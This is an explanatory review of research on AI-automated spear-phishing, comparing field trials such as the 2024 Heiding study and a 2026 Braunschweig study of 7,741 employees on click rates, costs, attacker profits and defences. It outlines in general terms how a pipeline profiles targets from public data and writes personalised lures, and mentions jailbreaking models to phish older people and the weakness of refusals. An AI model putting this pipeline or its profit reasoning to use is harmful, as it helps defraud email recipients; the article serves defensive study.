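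The content of the training may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, describes a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training worked better than teaching more rules. The result fits Vishwanath's view that people click out of habit, but it comes from a single experiment that predates AI-written phishing.

### Personal defences and the attacker's advantage

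Heiding and colleagues propose using the attacker's method for defence. A tool like theirs could profile each employee, work out which deceptions would be most likely to fool that person, and tailor training accordingly. A spam filter could use the same profile to decide which emails need a warning and to suggest how to respond. The profiles would also be valuable to anyone who stole them. The team has not reported a test of either use.

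Another proposal is to use the tool to find public information that helps attackers but doesn't benefit the person it describes, and ask that person to remove it. A researcher needs a public list of papers so that collaborators can find them, but may have no use for an old page listing personal interests. Removing such pages would make attackers' profiles less detailed, but the emails in the trial were mostly about the volunteers' work, which they have the most reason to keep public.

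The team also wants AI developers to test models for misuse in phishing before release, monitor for it afterwards, and be legally liable when their models enable it. Refusals alone are a weak safeguard because a good phishing email and a legitimate one can have the same text.

Heiding and colleagues think the incentives favour attackers for now. An attacker can start as soon as the tool works, while an organisation has to change its systems and get its staff to trust the new warnings. If 1% of email is phishing, a defender also has to screen 100 emails for each phishing email, which costs 34 to 89 cents at 2025 prices, while the attacker pays about five cents to send it. But the team calculated profits on the assumption that recipients and filters don't adapt, and accepts that the large profits may not last once they do.

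## Do the results hold in larger and later studies, and how great is the misuse risk?

By far the largest test of automated spear-phishing took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, where Czybik and colleagues sent test emails to 7,741 employees, more than 75 times as many people as in the 2024 trial. They presented their results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

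The study was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, so employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and student staff, could not opt out. A week before the first email, the team announced the exercise, linked to training material, and asked everyone to delete suspicious messages without clicking. The team sent the emails over the following two weeks, on dates it had not revealed.

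The automated search started with only an email address. It covered the top five web results for each address and found public information about 4,010 people, or 52% of the employees. Language models then condensed the results into a profile, picked a suitable invented sender and wrote the email. The team ran small, freely available models on its own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because a cautious attacker might also avoid commercial services. The 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost about $120, or $0.03 each, compared with about $0.04 each for Heiding and colleagues.

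| Email | Content | Delivered | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | A password-reset notice | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | An invitation to a staff survey | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Automated spear-phishing | Different for each person | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Hand-written spear-phishing | Different for each person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% rate is a share of the 3,310 emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of the emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4%.

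### How much did personalisation add?

In their abstract, Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where two of them work, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures start from the 10.0% click rate, which is 2.7 times the 3.7% for the generic AI-written email and 2.4 times the 4.1% for the human-written one. The paper also gives a factor of 2.74, which compares all spear-phishing emails with all generic ones, with hand-written emails included.

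All of these factors are probably too high, because the two kinds of email went to different groups of people. Only people with public information could receive a spear-phishing email, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. Among people who got a generic email, 3.6% of those without public information clicked, compared with 5.9% of those with it.

The team had also randomly picked 600 people with public information to receive generic emails, which allows a fairer comparison. The table below combines the results for the two generic emails and splits people by the length of their AI-written profiles.

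| Length of profile | Automated spear-phishing | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |

Among comparable people, automated personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.5. The emails also differed in subject, as they had in the 2024 trial. Most of the personalised ones were about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, not passwords or surveys. Choosing a subject to suit the recipient is part of personalisation, but the personal details alone may have raised the click rate by less.

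Personalisation added almost nothing for the people with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues think the models handled rich profiles badly and wrote vaguer emails from them, but their measurements only weakly support this. The emails typically reused 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% of those in the others, a small difference compared with the halving of the click rate. Another possibility is that many people with long profiles are established researchers, who get so many unsolicited conference invitations that they ignore them by habit. People with long profiles were no warier in general, since they clicked the generic emails as often as people with short profiles did.

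### Why 10% and not 54%?

The two teams agree that personalised emails get more clicks than generic ones and that AI makes them very cheap, but their figures for how many people click differ by a factor of five.

Expectations probably explain much of the gap. The 2024 volunteers had signed up for targeted marketing emails, while the Braunschweig employees knew they would receive fake phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them, so they treat their own rates as a lower bound. Rates for generic emails were also lower, at about 4% compared with 12% in the 2024 trial, though that 12% was only three clicks. Those emails used no research on the recipients, so the difference must come from the people, the setting or the emails' content.

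What the emails offered also mattered. The 2024 team had recruited university students and affiliates through campus flyers and university email groups, and an invitation to join a research project suits that group. The Braunschweig employees included administrators and technicians, who have less to gain from an academic exchange.

The 2024 tool also had more information to start with, since volunteers had given their affiliation and field at sign-up. The Braunschweig models were much weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sometimes combined information about different people with similar names. ChatGPT produced better profiles when Czybik and colleagues tried it on a few people who had consented.

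Better models and information would probably have raised the 10% rate, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a skilled person who wrote individual emails to the same workforce got only 24%, less than half the 2024 tool's rate.

Workplace click rates can also exceed 10%. Czybik and colleagues describe a study by Weinz and colleagues in which more than 30% of recipients clicked in response to AI-written emails without personal details, particularly in smaller companies. For a large workplace that trains and warns its staff, 10% is a much better estimate of the click rate than 54%. Nobody has run the same automated campaign on an unwarned workforce.

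### The human writer did better

A senior security researcher wrote the emails by hand, spending five minutes researching each of 100 people and two minutes writing each email. The team chose the 100 at random from the people with public information, so the comparison with the AI is fair. The researcher outperformed the AI by 14 percentage points, give or take about 9.

This contradicts the parity that Heiding and colleagues reported, but their expert wrote one email for everybody. The Braunschweig study compared individual AI emails with individual human ones, which is the relevant comparison for Herley's targeted attacker. One weakness is that a single person wrote all 100 human emails, and another expert might have done better or worse.

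Czybik and colleagues call the hand-written emails an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but one researcher spending seven minutes per target need not be the limit. The models in the study date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are far more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither task was phishing, but the human lead in Braunschweig may not hold with current models.

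### What a lower click rate does to the profits

Heiding and colleagues calculated how many people an attacker must target to recover the $16,120 cost of building the tool. The last column below uses a 10% click rate instead of their 54% and keeps all their other assumptions, including the global average wage. The figures in that column are new, and neither team has published them.

| Conversion rate | Targets needed at 54% | Targets needed at 10% |
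|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,300 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,450 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never breaks even |

At the middle conversion rate, each email now brings in 32 cents and costs about 9 cents, which leaves 23 cents instead of $1.63. An attacker therefore needs seven times as many targets to earn the same total. That increase is larger than the fall in the click rate because the cost of each email stays the same.

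At the US wage, the tool's hourly profit of $66 becomes a loss of about $18. The loss comes entirely from the minute of human time that the formula includes for each email, which costs 58 cents. In the Braunschweig system, the only human work on individual emails was a check for offensive content, which led the team to remove four of them. A criminal would skip that check. Building such a system may also take less than the 260 hours that Heiding and colleagues assumed, since Czybik and colleagues call theirs straightforward to implement. Halving the development cost would halve the number of targets needed.

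The tool's advantage is also smaller when measured against the human writer's results. Someone who spends seven minutes per target and gets 24% to click would make a profit of about $4 an hour, at the global wage of $2.25 an hour and the middle conversion rate. The tool would make about $14 an hour, a little over three times as much, which is well below the "up to 50 times" in the 2026 paper. But few people with that researcher's skills work for that wage, and the tool can also run overnight.

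### Older adults, and studies without real clicks

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen, two members of the original team, tested AI-written phishing on older people. They recruited 108 volunteers for a study of email behaviour through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in total, so 4.5% of the emails got a click, close to the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig.

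The emails came from shared templates, so the study did not test spear-phishing. It also had no human-written emails or younger participants for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the emails more effective or that older people are easier to deceive. One participant who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the payment.

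*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), an earlier study at a large US public university, is closer in size to the Braunschweig study. It covers about 9,000 employees over 11 months and examines lateral phishing, in which the message seems to come from inside the organisation. Czybik and colleagues summarise the result as AI-written emails matching human-written ones. But those emails were also fixed templates, so the result suggests that AI can write phishing emails as well as people can and provides little evidence about using AI to research individual targets.

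*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies from 2026 that measured people's judgements of personalised emails. In it, 180 US workers each rated eight emails that they were told were simulated phishing. GPT-4o wrote the emails from four levels of information. The lowest level had only the person's workplace, and the highest added their job, a co-worker and a shared project. The odds that people said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, and so about doubled across the four levels. People also rated the emails as more convincing with each level, but by only 2.4 points out of 100. Details that fitted the person's work helped, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The participants had supplied the details, so an attacker relying on web searches would make more mistakes.

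In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used AI models to generate more than 18,000 emails from posts on 200 public Instagram accounts. Participants in their user study found the AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. The team never sent the emails to the account holders, so there are no click rates. They also compared the emails with ordinary phishing, so the study doesn't show how well a person could have done with the same Instagram posts. Most of the emails used only one or two real details about the target, and the models invented most of the other names and places.

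A Brigham Young University study that was in the news in September 2026 is easy to confuse with *Engineered Persuasion*, because the same group ran both. Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reports that AI-written messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. The description fits an older pilot by Francia, Hansen and colleagues, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), in which 25 people ranked text messages written by GPT-4 and by students. The pilot is separate from the 2026 survey, but it was small and used an old model and novice human writers.

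### Are criminals doing this?

A reader of Lermen's online summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, was glad someone had tested the idea but wondered why scammers were not already fully exploiting it. The authors replied that it was "just a matter of time".

The reader had a point that criminals should have adopted automated spear-phishing quickly if it were as profitable as the 2024 figures suggest. One explanation is that the profits may be much smaller, given the lower click rate in Braunschweig. Criminals also have to turn clicks into money, and crude mass phishing may already give them enough work.

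They may also have adopted it without many people noticing, since a victim can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or a model wrote it. Francia and colleagues note that industry reports also can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted, because some count complaints and others count confirmed incidents or breaches.

There is good evidence that criminals use language models for fraud. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists who documented cases of people abducted to scam compounds in Southeast Asia and forced to use language models on their targets. This misuse still relies on human labour, unlike an agent that runs a campaign by itself.

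Evidence about phishing emails comes largely from companies that sell protection against them. In *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (The Hacker News, 2026), Proofpoint, an email security company, describes AI-crafted phishing and business email fraud that lack the familiar warning signs. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Proofpoint's detections rose 4.5-fold in Europe and 1.5-fold worldwide in a year. The rise could come from better detection as well as more phishing, and it is not evidence that AI wrote the emails.

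In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency considered them faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure. These warnings were not specific to phishing. They make it more plausible that criminals also automate phishing, but they are not evidence of how often it happens.

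### Who faces the greatest added risk?

An attacker may need only one click to break into an organisation. If 6% of people click a generic email and 10% click a personalised one, and each person decides independently, the chance of at least one click among ten people rises from 46% to 65%. Among 100 people, the generic email already has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one click. Automated personalisation therefore makes the most difference to small organisations and to individuals, whom attackers once had little reason to research.

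Filters may not help much. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 Braunschweig team's emails it was tested on. Czybik and colleagues therefore put the most weight on limiting the damage after a click, by requiring a second login step for important services and giving each account access only to what its owner needs. These precautions are old, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* likewise says that AI has made phishing more effective and widespread but that people's defences remain largely the same.
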